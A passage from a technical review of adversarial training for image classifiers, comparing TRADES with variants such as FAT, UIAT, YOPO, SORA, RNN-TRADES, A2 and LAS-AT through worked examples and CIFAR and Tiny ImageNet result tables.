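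In a model with a single weight θ and the loss $g = \theta\delta$, where the perturbation δ can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst perturbation at θ = 0.5 is δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so training lowers θ and with it the worst-case loss. If the search stops at δ = 0.2, the gradient is 0.2, and training still lowers θ, but more slowly. If the search ends at δ = −1, the gradient is −1, so training raises θ and increases the worst-case loss. An exact attack is therefore most valuable when an approximate one would push the weights in the wrong direction, rather than only slow training.

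The theorem also requires training to minimise the same loss that the attack maximises. Standard TRADES meets this condition because both use the KL divergence. If the attack maximises the cross-entropy instead, the perturbation it finds need not maximise the KL penalty, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a training step lowers the worst-case penalty. But even when the attack maximises the KL divergence exactly, the guarantee covers only the KL penalty, not the number of errors. The earlier example of a harmless perturbation showed that the two can differ.

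### More steps

Few studies have directly tested a more exact search inside TRADES. Gowal and colleagues found no significant gain from using more than ten PGD steps, but they reported this for their experiments in general and gave no separate figures for TRADES.

There is better evidence for PGD-AT. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with two-step and ten-step PGD, as baselines for its own method. Going from two steps to ten raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.7 to 4.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points. With a WideResNet-28, for example, robust accuracy rose from 42.69% to 47.17% and clean accuracy fell from 87.27% to 83.34%. Clean accuracy thus fell by about one point for each point of robust accuracy gained. If TRADES behaves similarly, a more exact attack would have much the same effect as a larger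 β, at least up to ten steps.

None of these studies puts Auto-PGD, the adaptive version of PGD from AutoAttack, inside TRADES. I expect it to help most in the unstable runs that Li and colleagues described, where ten-step PGD stopped at poor perturbations and the network only looked robust. In a stable run, PGD probably gets close enough to the maximum that Auto-PGD would add little.

### When the KL attack finds a harmless perturbation

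Changing the loss that the attack climbs can make a bigger difference, especially for an image that the network already gets wrong. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the clean prediction is

$$p(x) = (0.3,\ 0.6,\ 0.1).$$

Suppose also that the attack can reach either of two perturbed predictions:

| Perturbed prediction | KL divergence from clean prediction | Cross-entropy with true label |
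|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| (0.05, 0.85, 0.1) | 0.33 | 3.00 |

The first perturbation corrects the network's mistake, and the second makes it worse. Maximising the KL divergence produces the first, because the first changes the prediction more, whereas maximising the cross-entropy produces the second.

The cross-entropy attack is not necessarily better for training, because the TRADES penalty pulls the clean and perturbed predictions towards each other. After the KL attack, the penalty raises the score of the correct class on the clean image, which is helpful, and lowers it on the perturbed copy, which is not. After the cross-entropy attack, it lowers the score on the clean image and raises it on the perturbed copy. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the clean score of the correct class is then 0.44, so at β = 6 the penalty pushes that score down with a strength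 of 2.6, while the clean cross-entropy loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.7.

So in this example the KL attack is ineffective as an attack, but the cross-entropy attack can make TRADES reinforce a mistake on the clean image. We can't tell from the example which effect is larger, because the same weights produce both predictions. The example also applies only to images that the network misclassifies, which were 13% of the CIFAR-10 training images in the experiment that led to MART.

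### Six combinations of attack and loss

Gowal and colleagues tested the question on CIFAR-10 by combining two outer losses with three attack losses. Besides the KL divergence and the cross-entropy, they used the margin loss

$$\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x') - f_y(x'),$$

which is the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. It becomes positive exactly when the network makes a mistake, so it follows the error more closely than the other two do.

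They trained a WRN-28-10 for each combination, with and without 500,000 extra images, and tested each model with two attacks. The weaker was a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss (PGD-40), and the stronger was their mixture of AutoAttack components and MultiTargeted.

| Outer loss | Attack loss | Clean | Clean, extra images | PGD-40 | PGD-40, extra images | Strong attacks | Strong attacks, extra images |
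|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 88.36% | 53.85% | 61.11% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 89.12% | 54.19% | 61.25% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 86.88% | 54.47% | 61.37% | 51.28% | 57.82% |
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 90.93% | 53.87% | 61.46% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT | KL | 88.21% | 91.86% | 50.67% | 59.49% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
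| PGD-AT | Margin | 85.12% | 90.01% | 54.72% | 61.53% | 48.79% | 55.18% |

Without extra images, TRADES was 0.85 points more robust with the cross-entropy attack than with its usual KL attack. With extra images, it was 0.47 points less robust. Ten repeated PGD-AT runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points without extra images and 0.25 with them. If TRADES varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 and 0.35 points, respectively. The gain of 0.85 is about 2.6 standard deviations, so it is probably real. The loss of 0.47 is only 1.3 standard deviations and could easily be chance.

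If the reversal is real, the labels may explain it. A separate classifier labelled the extra images, and some of its labels must be wrong. The cross-entropy attack pushes each image away from its label, so a wrong label sends the image in the wrong direction, whereas the KL attack doesn't use labels.

The differences in clean accuracy are also inconclusive. Without extra images, the cross-entropy attack gave 0.27 points higher clean accuracy, which means little when repeated PGD-AT runs varied by 1.20. With extra images, it gave 0.76 points higher clean accuracy but lower robustness, so TRADES may only have moved along the same accuracy–robustness frontier. Only the result without extra images suggests a better trade-off, and confirming it would take repeated runs at several values of β.

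The choice between the KL divergence and the cross-entropy matters more for PGD-AT. In training without extra images, switching to the KL attack raised clean accuracy by 3.36 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.27 points. This may be because, as in the three-class example, the KL attack can move a misclassified image towards its correct class. The cross-entropy at the perturbed copy is then low, so the network learns little from it. Training on these easier images tends to favour clean accuracy.

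#### Masking under the margin attack

The margin attack should have an advantage if following the error closely matters most, and it seems to have one under PGD-40. In that test, PGD-AT with the margin attack has the highest robust accuracy of the six combinations, both with and without extra images. Under the stronger attacks, that combination ranks fifth without extra images and last with them.

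Its accuracy drops between the two tests by 5.93 points without extra images and 6.35 points with them, compared with about 3 points for PGD-AT with the cross-entropy attack. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking. The weaker test maximizes the same margin loss as the attack used in training, so a network that has learned to make that search fail will pass the test.

One possible reason is that the margin loss involves only two classes at a time. Training can make the model robust to perturbations toward the strongest wrong class while leaving it vulnerable to perturbations toward other classes, which a single PGD search may miss. MultiTargeted finds them because it attacks each wrong class separately.

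TRADES reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the margin attack, its accuracy drops by 3.19 points without extra images and 3.55 with them, compared with 1.94 and 1.66 for the KL attack. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the probabilities of all classes, even when the attack used only two. TRADES is also still less robust with the margin attack than with the KL attack, by 0.63 points without extra images and 1.63 with them. The second gap is far larger than the run-to-run noise.

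### Giving the attacker a different goal from the defender

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attack should maximise the margin anyway. In PGD-AT, the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the defender minimises, which makes training a zero-sum game. Cross-entropy is a sensible loss for the defender because it is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor), so lowering it keeps the error low. But raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily increase the error, so cross-entropy is a poor objective for the attacker.

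For example, suppose the first class is correct and an attack can choose between two perturbations, which give the predictions (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so a cross-entropy attack picks the first, even though the network still classifies that image correctly. An attack on the margin would pick the second, which causes a mistake.

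Their formulation therefore has two levels. For each image, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\neq y}\big(f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big),$$

and the defender then minimises the cross-entropy at $x+\delta^*$. To solve the attacker's problem, Robey and colleagues run one search for each wrong class and keep the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image instead of one.

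Nominally, this is the same combination of PGD-AT and the margin attack that did so badly in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues. The important difference may be the separate search for each class, because blocking the search toward one class is then less likely to mask a weakness. Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of standard methods, without robust overfitting. They compared their method with TRADES but did not use their attack inside it, so whether nine searches would also prevent the masking in TRADES is unknown.

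### Friendly adversarial training

All the attacks discussed so far try to do as much damage as possible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that this is often too much. They plotted the activations inside a small network and found that full-strength PGD mixed perturbed images of one class with those of another. Training a network to separate such images may worsen its decision boundary for clean ones.

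Their alternative, friendly adversarial training (FAT), looks for a perturbation that fools the network only slightly. Among the perturbed images that the network misclassifies by at least a small margin ρ, it chooses the one with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f(x'),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f(x'),y) - \min_k \ell(f(x'),k) \ge \rho.$$

The reasoning is that robust error counts mistakes regardless of how bad they are. If the network still classifies every perturbed image correctly, the attack maximises the loss as usual.

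#### The stopping rule inside TRADES

FAT approximates this by stopping PGD early, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined it with TRADES. The search starts from the clean image plus a little noise and takes at most ten steps to increase the KL divergence. Before each step, it checks whether the network misclassifies the current perturbed image. If so, it uses up one of τ extra steps, or stops if none are left. The search therefore stops at the first mistake when τ = 0, and always runs all ten steps when τ = 10, which gives ordinary TRADES.

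The network already misclassifies the earlier image with the clean prediction (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), so with τ = 0 the search normally stops before its first step. The perturbed copy then differs from the original only by the initial noise, and the penalty is almost zero. Training uses neither of the two awkward perturbations, and the network learns the correct label for the clean image.

The rule also strengthens the attack as the network becomes better able to resist it. A step or two may be enough to fool the network early in training, but the search needs more steps later. Stopping early saves computation because the easiest images to attack need the fewest steps.

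Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained WRN-34-10s on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the figures in the original TRADES paper:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 1 | 89.94% | 49.70% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6, trained at 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

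At β = 6, FAT raised clean accuracy by 1.68 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.63. Choosing a smaller β gives nearly the same trade-off. In the original ResNet-18 experiments, lowering β from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 2.10 points and lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.97. This similarity is expected, since stopping the search early and lowering β both make the penalty smaller.

The result at β = 1 is more promising, because both accuracies rose. But the 0.56-point gain in robustness is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.65 that Zhang, Xu and colleagues report for FAT in this setting. Li and colleagues also found gradient masking most often at low values of β, and the FAT comparison didn't use AutoAttack. Training at 16/255 adds about a point of robustness but loses the gain in clean accuracy. A larger training radius usually raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy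 in this way.

The paper also leaves some doubt about which loss these networks minimised. Its formula for FAT for TRADES applies the cross-entropy to the clean image, as TRADES does, but its pseudocode applies it to the perturbed copy. The pseudocode's loss would mix PGD-AT and TRADES, so any difference from TRADES could come from either the changed attack or the changed loss.

The highest clean accuracy in the table is 89.94%, more than five points below the 95.29% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training in the TRADES paper. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that networks can become robust "without compromising the natural generalization".

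### Inverse adversarial examples

FAT barely attacks misclassified images. In 2023, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* to keep the attack at full strength and replace the clean prediction that serves as its target. They ranked test images by their loss and found that an attack reduced accuracy more in the half with higher losses. They argue that making the clean and adversarial predictions agree may do harm if the network is already wrong about the clean image.

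They therefore run PGD in reverse. An inverse adversarial example $\check x$ is a slightly altered image that the network classifies more confidently and more correctly than the original. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\hat x),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\check x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big),$$

where $\hat x$ comes from an ordinary ten-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy. After the first part of training, the method replaces $p(\check x)$ with a running average over past epochs to make the target more stable.

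In the three-class example, the inverse example could be the perturbation that gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which the KL attack in TRADES would have treated as the worst case. The adversarial example would be the one that gives (0.05, 0.85, 0.1). The KL divergence between these two predictions is 2.00, compared with 0.33 between the clean prediction and the same adversarial prediction. Lowering the first divergence pulls the adversarial prediction towards the correct class rather than towards the network's original mistake.

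Finding a separate inverse example for every image would take almost as long as the attack itself. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead keep one shared perturbation for each class and update it with a single gradient step per batch. They also add a term that keeps the network's internal features for the inverse example close to those of the clean image and far from those of the adversarial one. They call this universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT). An even faster "one-off" version computes the targets in one epoch and reuses them for the rest of training.

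They compared UIAT with other methods using ResNet-18s. These are the results under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.80% | 47.68% | 57.39% | 23.18% | 92.46% | 46.07% |
| TRADES | 82.45% | 48.88% | 54.36% | 23.14% | 90.63% | 52.62% |
| HAT | 84.86% | 48.85% | 58.73% | 23.34% | 92.06% | 52.06% |
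| UIAT | 85.01% | 49.11% | 59.55% | 25.73% | 93.28% | 52.45% |
| UIAT, one-off | 84.98% | 49.05% | 60.01% | 25.45% | 93.14% | 52.49% |

UIAT's clean accuracy is 2.6 to 5.2 points higher than that of TRADES. Its robust accuracy is 2.59 points higher on CIFAR-100 and practically the same on the other two datasets. Because the comparison includes only one setting of TRADES, we can't tell how much of the improvement a different β would achieve. But the CIFAR-100 gain is large on both measures, and changing β would normally raise one while lowering the other.

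UIAT is an alternative to TRADES, not a version of it with a new attack. It applies the cross-entropy to perturbed images, as PGD-AT does, and uses the standard PGD attack. Its gain probably comes from the better target, as LBGAT's seemed to. On CIFAR-10, UIAT's results also barely differ from those of HAT, which has a similar lead over TRADES in clean accuracy.

### YOPO, a cheaper search for TRADES

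The remaining methods try to save time on the ten PGD steps, which account for most of the cost of training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, noticed that the perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. If $f_0$ is that layer and $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta L = q\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta).$$

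Calculating $q$ requires a pass through the whole network, but the other factor needs only the first layer. YOPO therefore calculates $q$ once, keeps it fixed for $n$ small updates of the perturbation, and then recalculates it. After $m$ rounds, it has made $m \times n$ updates with only $m$ full passes. It also adds up the weight gradients from all $m$ rounds, whereas PGD-AT uses only the gradient at the final perturbation.

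The saving has a drawback when the first layer is a plain convolution. Such a layer is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. With $q$ fixed, all $n$ updates therefore move in the same direction and amount to one larger step. Twelve updates in three rounds are then closer to three large PGD steps than to twelve small ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combined YOPO with TRADES and trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

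| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten PGD steps | 86.14% | 44.50% | 633 minutes |
| TRADES with YOPO, 3 rounds of 4 updates | 87.82% | 46.13% | 259 minutes |
| TRADES with YOPO, 2 rounds of 5 updates | 88.15% | 42.48% | 218 minutes |

With three rounds, YOPO reached higher clean and robust accuracy in 41% of the training time. With two, it gained two points of clean accuracy and lost two of robust accuracy. The time saved is convincing, but the three-round gain in robustness is less so, because it is only 1.63 points under PGD-20. Training with attacks that use little compute is a known cause of gradient masking, which PGD-20 can miss. The same comparison also used Carlini and Wagner's attack, but that left accuracy at about 59%, well above the accuracy under PGD-20, so it doesn't help rule out masking.

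If the gain is real, a plausible cause is the extra weight gradients from the intermediate perturbations, which let the network learn from several versions of each image instead of only the most damaging one. A better solution of the inner problem is probably not the cause, since YOPO solves that problem less accurately.

### SORA and single-step attacks

Single-step attacks save even more time but risk catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch, while its accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. Teymourian and colleagues examined a network that had collapsed after training with steps of 8/255. It resisted single steps of some sizes, such as 6/255, but not others, such as 2/255. Training had made the network robust at the points the attack produced, but not throughout the space between those points and the original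 inputs.

Their method, SORA, uses the curvature of the loss to decide how far to step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image, $s$ its sign and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Near the starting point,

$$L(x+\alpha s) \approx L(x) + \alpha\, g^\top s + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, s^\top H s.$$

If the loss curves downwards in this direction, the best step is $\alpha^* = -g^\top s / (s^\top H s)$. A longer step would overshoot the peak. Calculating $H$ directly would be far too slow, but the gradient $g'$ at the perturbed image reveals how the slope has changed. This leads to the practical rule

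$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1 - s^\top g'/\|g\|_1}\right),$$

with the maximum step of $2\epsilon$ whenever the ratio $s^\top g'/\|g\|_1$ is 1 or more. If the slope falls to 60% of its original value, for example, the step is 0.05, or about 13/255. If it falls to zero, the step is 0.02, or about 5/255.

Training already calculates $g$ for the attack, and it obtains $g'$ with almost no extra computation when it updates the weights. SORA averages the ratio over past batches and uses the average for the next batch. It also gives each pixel value its own random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$, so that the network can't learn to defend against perturbations at only one distance.

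TRADES appears in these experiments only as an expensive comparison. The CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack were:

| Network | SORA clean | SORA robust | TRADES clean | TRADES robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 78.45% | 46.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.68% | 43.97% | 78.19% | 46.42% |
| WideResNet-28 | 83.44% | 44.96% | 80.43% | 47.77% |

SORA needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, compared with twelve and eleven for TRADES. Its robust accuracy is 2.5 to 2.8 points lower than that of TRADES, and its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 3.0 points higher. On all three networks, ten-step PGD-AT's robust accuracy is at least two points higher than SORA's, and its clean accuracy is at most about half a point lower.

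The curvature rule also does little on CIFAR-10, where SORA used the maximum step in all but a few early batches. It matters much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training often collapses. Removing the rule there lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

Putting SORA inside TRADES would take more than swapping one attack for the other. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and curves upwards around it, so SORA's rule would tend to return the maximum step there and the curvature would be of no use to the attack. SORA's cross-entropy attack would fit more naturally, since Gowal and colleagues have shown that TRADES can work with one.

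## Do learned attack generators add to TRADES?

A learned attack generator replaces some of PGD's fixed rules with a network that trains alongside the classifier. Between 2020 and 2022, three research groups combined such a generator with TRADES, and robust accuracy rose in all their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the gains ranged from 0.75 to 1.95 points under each group's strongest attack. It is much less clear that better attacks caused these gains. One of the generators also changed the perturbation radius and probably β. That generator gave better results without TRADES on two of the three datasets its designers tested.

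### A network that outputs the perturbation

PGD searches for a perturbation from scratch on every image, although the searches are similar because they all attack the same network with the same loss. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) trains a convolutional network, the generator, to exploit these similarities. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for every pixel value, and multiplying these numbers by ε keeps the perturbation within the radius. Each training step updates the generator to raise the cross-entropy on the perturbed images and the classifier to lower it.

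The simplest version of the generator receives only the image. Another version also receives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is the information PGD uses for a step. A two-step version applies the gradient-based generator twice in a row. Jiang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10s on CIFAR-10:

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, 100-step PGD | Time per epoch |
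|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported | 1,311 s |
| Generator, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | not reported | 294 s |
| Generator, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 s |
| Generator, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 s |

The image-only generator left the classifier with no robustness. It probably failed because it had to predict which perturbations would raise the loss of a classifier that was changing at every step. The later generators all use the classifier's gradient in some way.

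The two-step generator took 61% as long as PGD and seems to have produced a more robust network. However, the accuracies in the PGD row are those Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, so the training recipes may differ. Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD network themselves on CIFAR-100, where the two-step generator raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 22.06% to 29.75% and lowered clean accuracy from 62.68% to 60.95%.

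They did not use AutoAttack, and another of their results suggests that this matters. They also used the generator in adversarial interpolation training, which alters the labels as well as the images, and reported 73.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. Only the best networks on RobustBench come close to that under AutoAttack, and most of them needed huge amounts of synthetic training data. The result is more likely due to gradient masking than to a real gain of this size.

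### RNN-TRADES

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept PGD's sequence of small updates but trained a network to set the size of each one. They first checked on MNIST that step size matters, using a line search, which tries a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Choosing the step size this way for each update increased robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD. A line search is too slow for regular training, so they replaced it with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which passes information from one step to the next.

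The memory $h_t$ consists of ten numbers for each pixel value. If $g_t$ is the gradient for that pixel value at step $t$, the RNN computes the update $u_t$ and the next memory as

$$u_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t).$$

$V$ and $U$ contain 10 weights each, and $W$ contains 100. The same 120 weights apply to every pixel value of every image. The formulas have no constant terms, because a constant would keep changing the image after it had reached a maximum of the loss.

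A simplified example with a single memory number shows how the RNN differs from PGD. Suppose $V = 0.02$, $U = 1{,}000$ and $W = 0.5$, and the first three gradients for a pixel value are 0.001, 0.001 and −0.0005. The RNN's updates are about +3.9/255, +4.5/255 and −0.3/255. PGD with a step size of 2/255 would move by +2/255, +2/255 and −2/255. The RNN can take longer steps while the gradient keeps its direction and nearly stop when it reverses.

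In RNN-TRADES, one training step works as follows:

1. The procedure adds a little noise to each image, as TRADES does, and sets the memory to zero.
2. It calculates the gradient of the TRADES penalty, passes it to the RNN, applies the update and clips the result to the radius. It repeats this ten times.
3. It adds up the penalties after all ten updates, with weights rising from 1 to 10, and changes the RNN's weights to raise this total. Counting the early updates rewards an attack that works quickly.
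4. It changes the classifier's weights to lower the clean cross-entropy plus β times the final penalty.

The attack and the outer loss therefore use the same penalty, as in ordinary TRADES, and the radius stays fixed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues predicted that a better solver for the inner problem would produce a better defence, and RNN-TRADES is a fairly direct test of that.

Xiong and Hsieh trained networks with both losses and both attacks on CIFAR-10. They ran each method five times and reported the lowest accuracy. In each pair below, clean accuracy comes first, followed by the lowest robust accuracy under any of five attacks, in per cent:

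| Network | PGD-AT | TRADES | RNN with the PGD-AT loss | RNN-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 81.11 / 40.75 | 78.08 / 45.94 | 81.22 / 42.89 | 80.76 / 47.23 |
| WideResNet | 86.28 / 45.13 | 85.89 / 52.68 | 85.92 / 45.98 | 84.21 / 54.11 |

With VGG-16, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections, the RNN raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of TRADES. With the WideResNet, it raised robust accuracy by 1.43 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.68, the same kind of trade-off that a larger β produces. The robust gain also depends on the attack. It was 3.00 points under 100-step PGD but only 0.43 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and these tests don't show how much would remain under AutoAttack.

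The RNN's attack is also only slightly stronger than PGD. The VGG-16 trained with TRADES kept 48.83% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, 48.38% against ten steps of the RNN's attack, and 48.30% against a hundred steps of PGD. The RNN therefore lowered accuracy nearly as much as the longer PGD attack did, but only by about half a point compared with ten-step PGD. Using the RNN roughly doubled the training time.

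Xiong and Hsieh also tested L2LDA, an earlier method with a convolutional generator of about 500,000 weights. It was less robust than PGD-AT on both networks and took more than four times as long per epoch as RNN-TRADES, so a larger generator isn't necessarily better.

### A2 chooses the type of step

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, let the attacker choose from a menu at every step. The menu has seven entries:

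- a step along the gradient or along its sign;
- either of these with momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction;
- Gaussian or uniform random noise;
- no change at all, which lets the attack stop early.

Ten steps allow $7^{10}$ sequences, or about 282 million. At each step, A2 turns the current gradient into a short list of numbers and compares it with a learned list for each entry. The better the match, the more likely A2 is to pick that entry. It sets the step size in a similar way, as a weighted average of five sizes. The perturbation must stay within 8/255.

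Picking one entry at random is a discrete choice, so the attacker's weights can't be trained through it with ordinary gradients. Xu and colleagues use a standard method, the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation. They can then train the attacker by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss.

These are their AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10s on CIFAR-10:

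| Outer loss or method | PGD clean | PGD robust | A2 clean | A2 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30% | 47.04% | 84.54% | 48.36% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 53.08% | 85.54% | 55.03% |
| MART | 84.17% | 51.10% | 84.53% | 52.38% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 54.04% | 87.54% | 54.86% |

A2 helped TRADES more than the other methods, raising clean accuracy by 0.89 points and robust accuracy by 1.95. It added little computation, as an epoch of AWP took 970 seconds with A2 and 920 without. Because the radius was fixed and robustness was measured with AutoAttack, this appears to be the best evidence that a better attack improves the trade-off of TRADES.

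The baselines weaken this evidence. Jiang and colleagues quote the same two accuracies as the PGD-AT row for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but they give 47.04% as the accuracy under 20-step PGD, not AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for that network under AutoAttack. The 53.08% for TRADES matches their measurement of an earlier TRADES network. Xu and colleagues write that they trained the models themselves, but at least some of the baseline figures seem to come from older networks. If so, part of the gain could come from a different training recipe.

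This also makes it impossible to tell whether the benefits of A2 and TRADES are additive. With the printed figures, TRADES alone gains 6.04 points over PGD-AT, A2 alone gains 1.32, and the combination gains 7.99, slightly more than the sum. If the PGD-AT figure should be 44.04%, the separate gains become 9.04 and 4.32 points, and the combination gains 10.99, well below their sum.

The gain from using A2 in TRADES is also large given how little A2 strengthens the attack. On a fixed network trained with TRADES and AWP, ten-step PGD left 60.22% accuracy, ten-step A2 left 59.67% and 20-step PGD left 59.64%. Ten-step A2 is thus about as strong as 20-step PGD, and Gowal and colleagues found no significant benefit from training with more than ten steps. The variety of A2's attacks may have helped more than their added strength. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, A2 kept using a diverse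 mix of steps and behaved like friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack once it succeeds.

Weight perturbation is probably not a hidden cause, although A2 uses code written for AWP. The TRADES command in *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training*, the guide to that code, delays weight perturbation for 200 epochs, but the TRADES networks trained for only 120.

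### LAS-AT chooses the settings of PGD

The generator that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022 sets the radius, step size and number of steps for an otherwise ordinary PGD attack. PGD still computes the individual steps and alters the image. The generator, which they call the strategy network, is a ResNet-18. For each image, it outputs a probability for every allowed value of each setting. The procedure draws one combination from these probabilities, runs PGD with it and trains the classifier on the result.

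PGD can't pass a useful gradient back to choices such as "twelve steps instead of eleven". Jia and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that needs only a score for each choice. The score is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = \mathcal{L}_1 + 2\mathcal{L}_2 + 4\mathcal{L}_3.$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the classifier's loss on the perturbed image, so it rewards a damaging attack. The other two terms are computed after the classifier takes one training step on that image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is minus the updated classifier's loss under a standard ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ is minus its loss on the clean image. These terms reward attack settings that improve training, even if another attack would do more damage.

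If $a_n$ is the combination drawn for image $x_n$ and $\phi$ stands for the strategy network's weights, REINFORCE estimates the direction in which to change them as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_0(x_n)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a_n \mid x_n).$$

For example, suppose the network gives radii of 8/255 and 12/255 equal probability, and these are the losses:

| Radius | Loss on perturbed image | Loss under standard PGD after the step | Clean loss after the step | Score |
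|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.49 | −2.98 |
| 12/255 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | −2.70 |

Both scores are negative, so drawing either radius makes the network less likely to draw it again. The drop is larger for 8/255, so over many draws the network shifts towards 12/255.

The example also shows a weakness of the score. A larger radius contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so an exact attack could never have a lower $\mathcal{L}_1$ at the larger radius. The other two terms can favour a smaller radius, but a single training step usually changes them only slightly. The strategy network may therefore learn to choose large radii without learning much about attacking a particular image. In a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, its choices did shift from covering the whole range of 3/255 to 15/255 to being dominated by a few large values.

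With the PGD-AT loss, a ResNet-18 trained using $\mathcal{L}_1$ alone reached 81.83% clean accuracy and 49.06% under AutoAttack. Adding either $\mathcal{L}_2$ or $\mathcal{L}_3$ to $\mathcal{L}_1$ changed each accuracy by less than 0.3 points, while using all three terms gave 82.30% and 49.89%. Combining all three may therefore help, but these differences are small for results from single runs.

### TRADES and LAS-AT, separately and together

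Jia and colleagues tested both losses with and without the strategy network, which makes it possible to separate the two contributions. LAS-AT refers here to the version with the PGD-AT loss, and LAS-TRADES to the version with TRADES. Each pair lists clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | LAS-AT | LAS-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
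| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.17 / 51.69 | 85.72 / 53.40 | 86.23 / 53.58 | 85.24 / 54.15 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 60.89 / 27.86 | 58.61 / 25.94 | 61.80 / 29.03 | 60.62 / 28.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 43.98 / 13.78 | 39.16 / 12.32 | 44.86 / 16.74 | 41.38 / 14.08 |

The changes in robust accuracy relative to PGD-AT, in points, are:

| Dataset | TRADES alone | Strategy network alone | Sum | Both together |
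|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.71 | +1.89 | +3.60 | +2.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.92 | +1.17 | −0.75 | +0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −1.46 | +2.96 | +1.50 | +0.30 |

On CIFAR-10, combining TRADES with the strategy network gives more robustness than either alone, but the gain is 1.14 points less than the sum of their separate gains. The benefits may overlap because both methods make the start of training easier. Dong and colleagues found that models trained with TRADES first learn to classify clean images, and the strategy network starts with many small perturbations.

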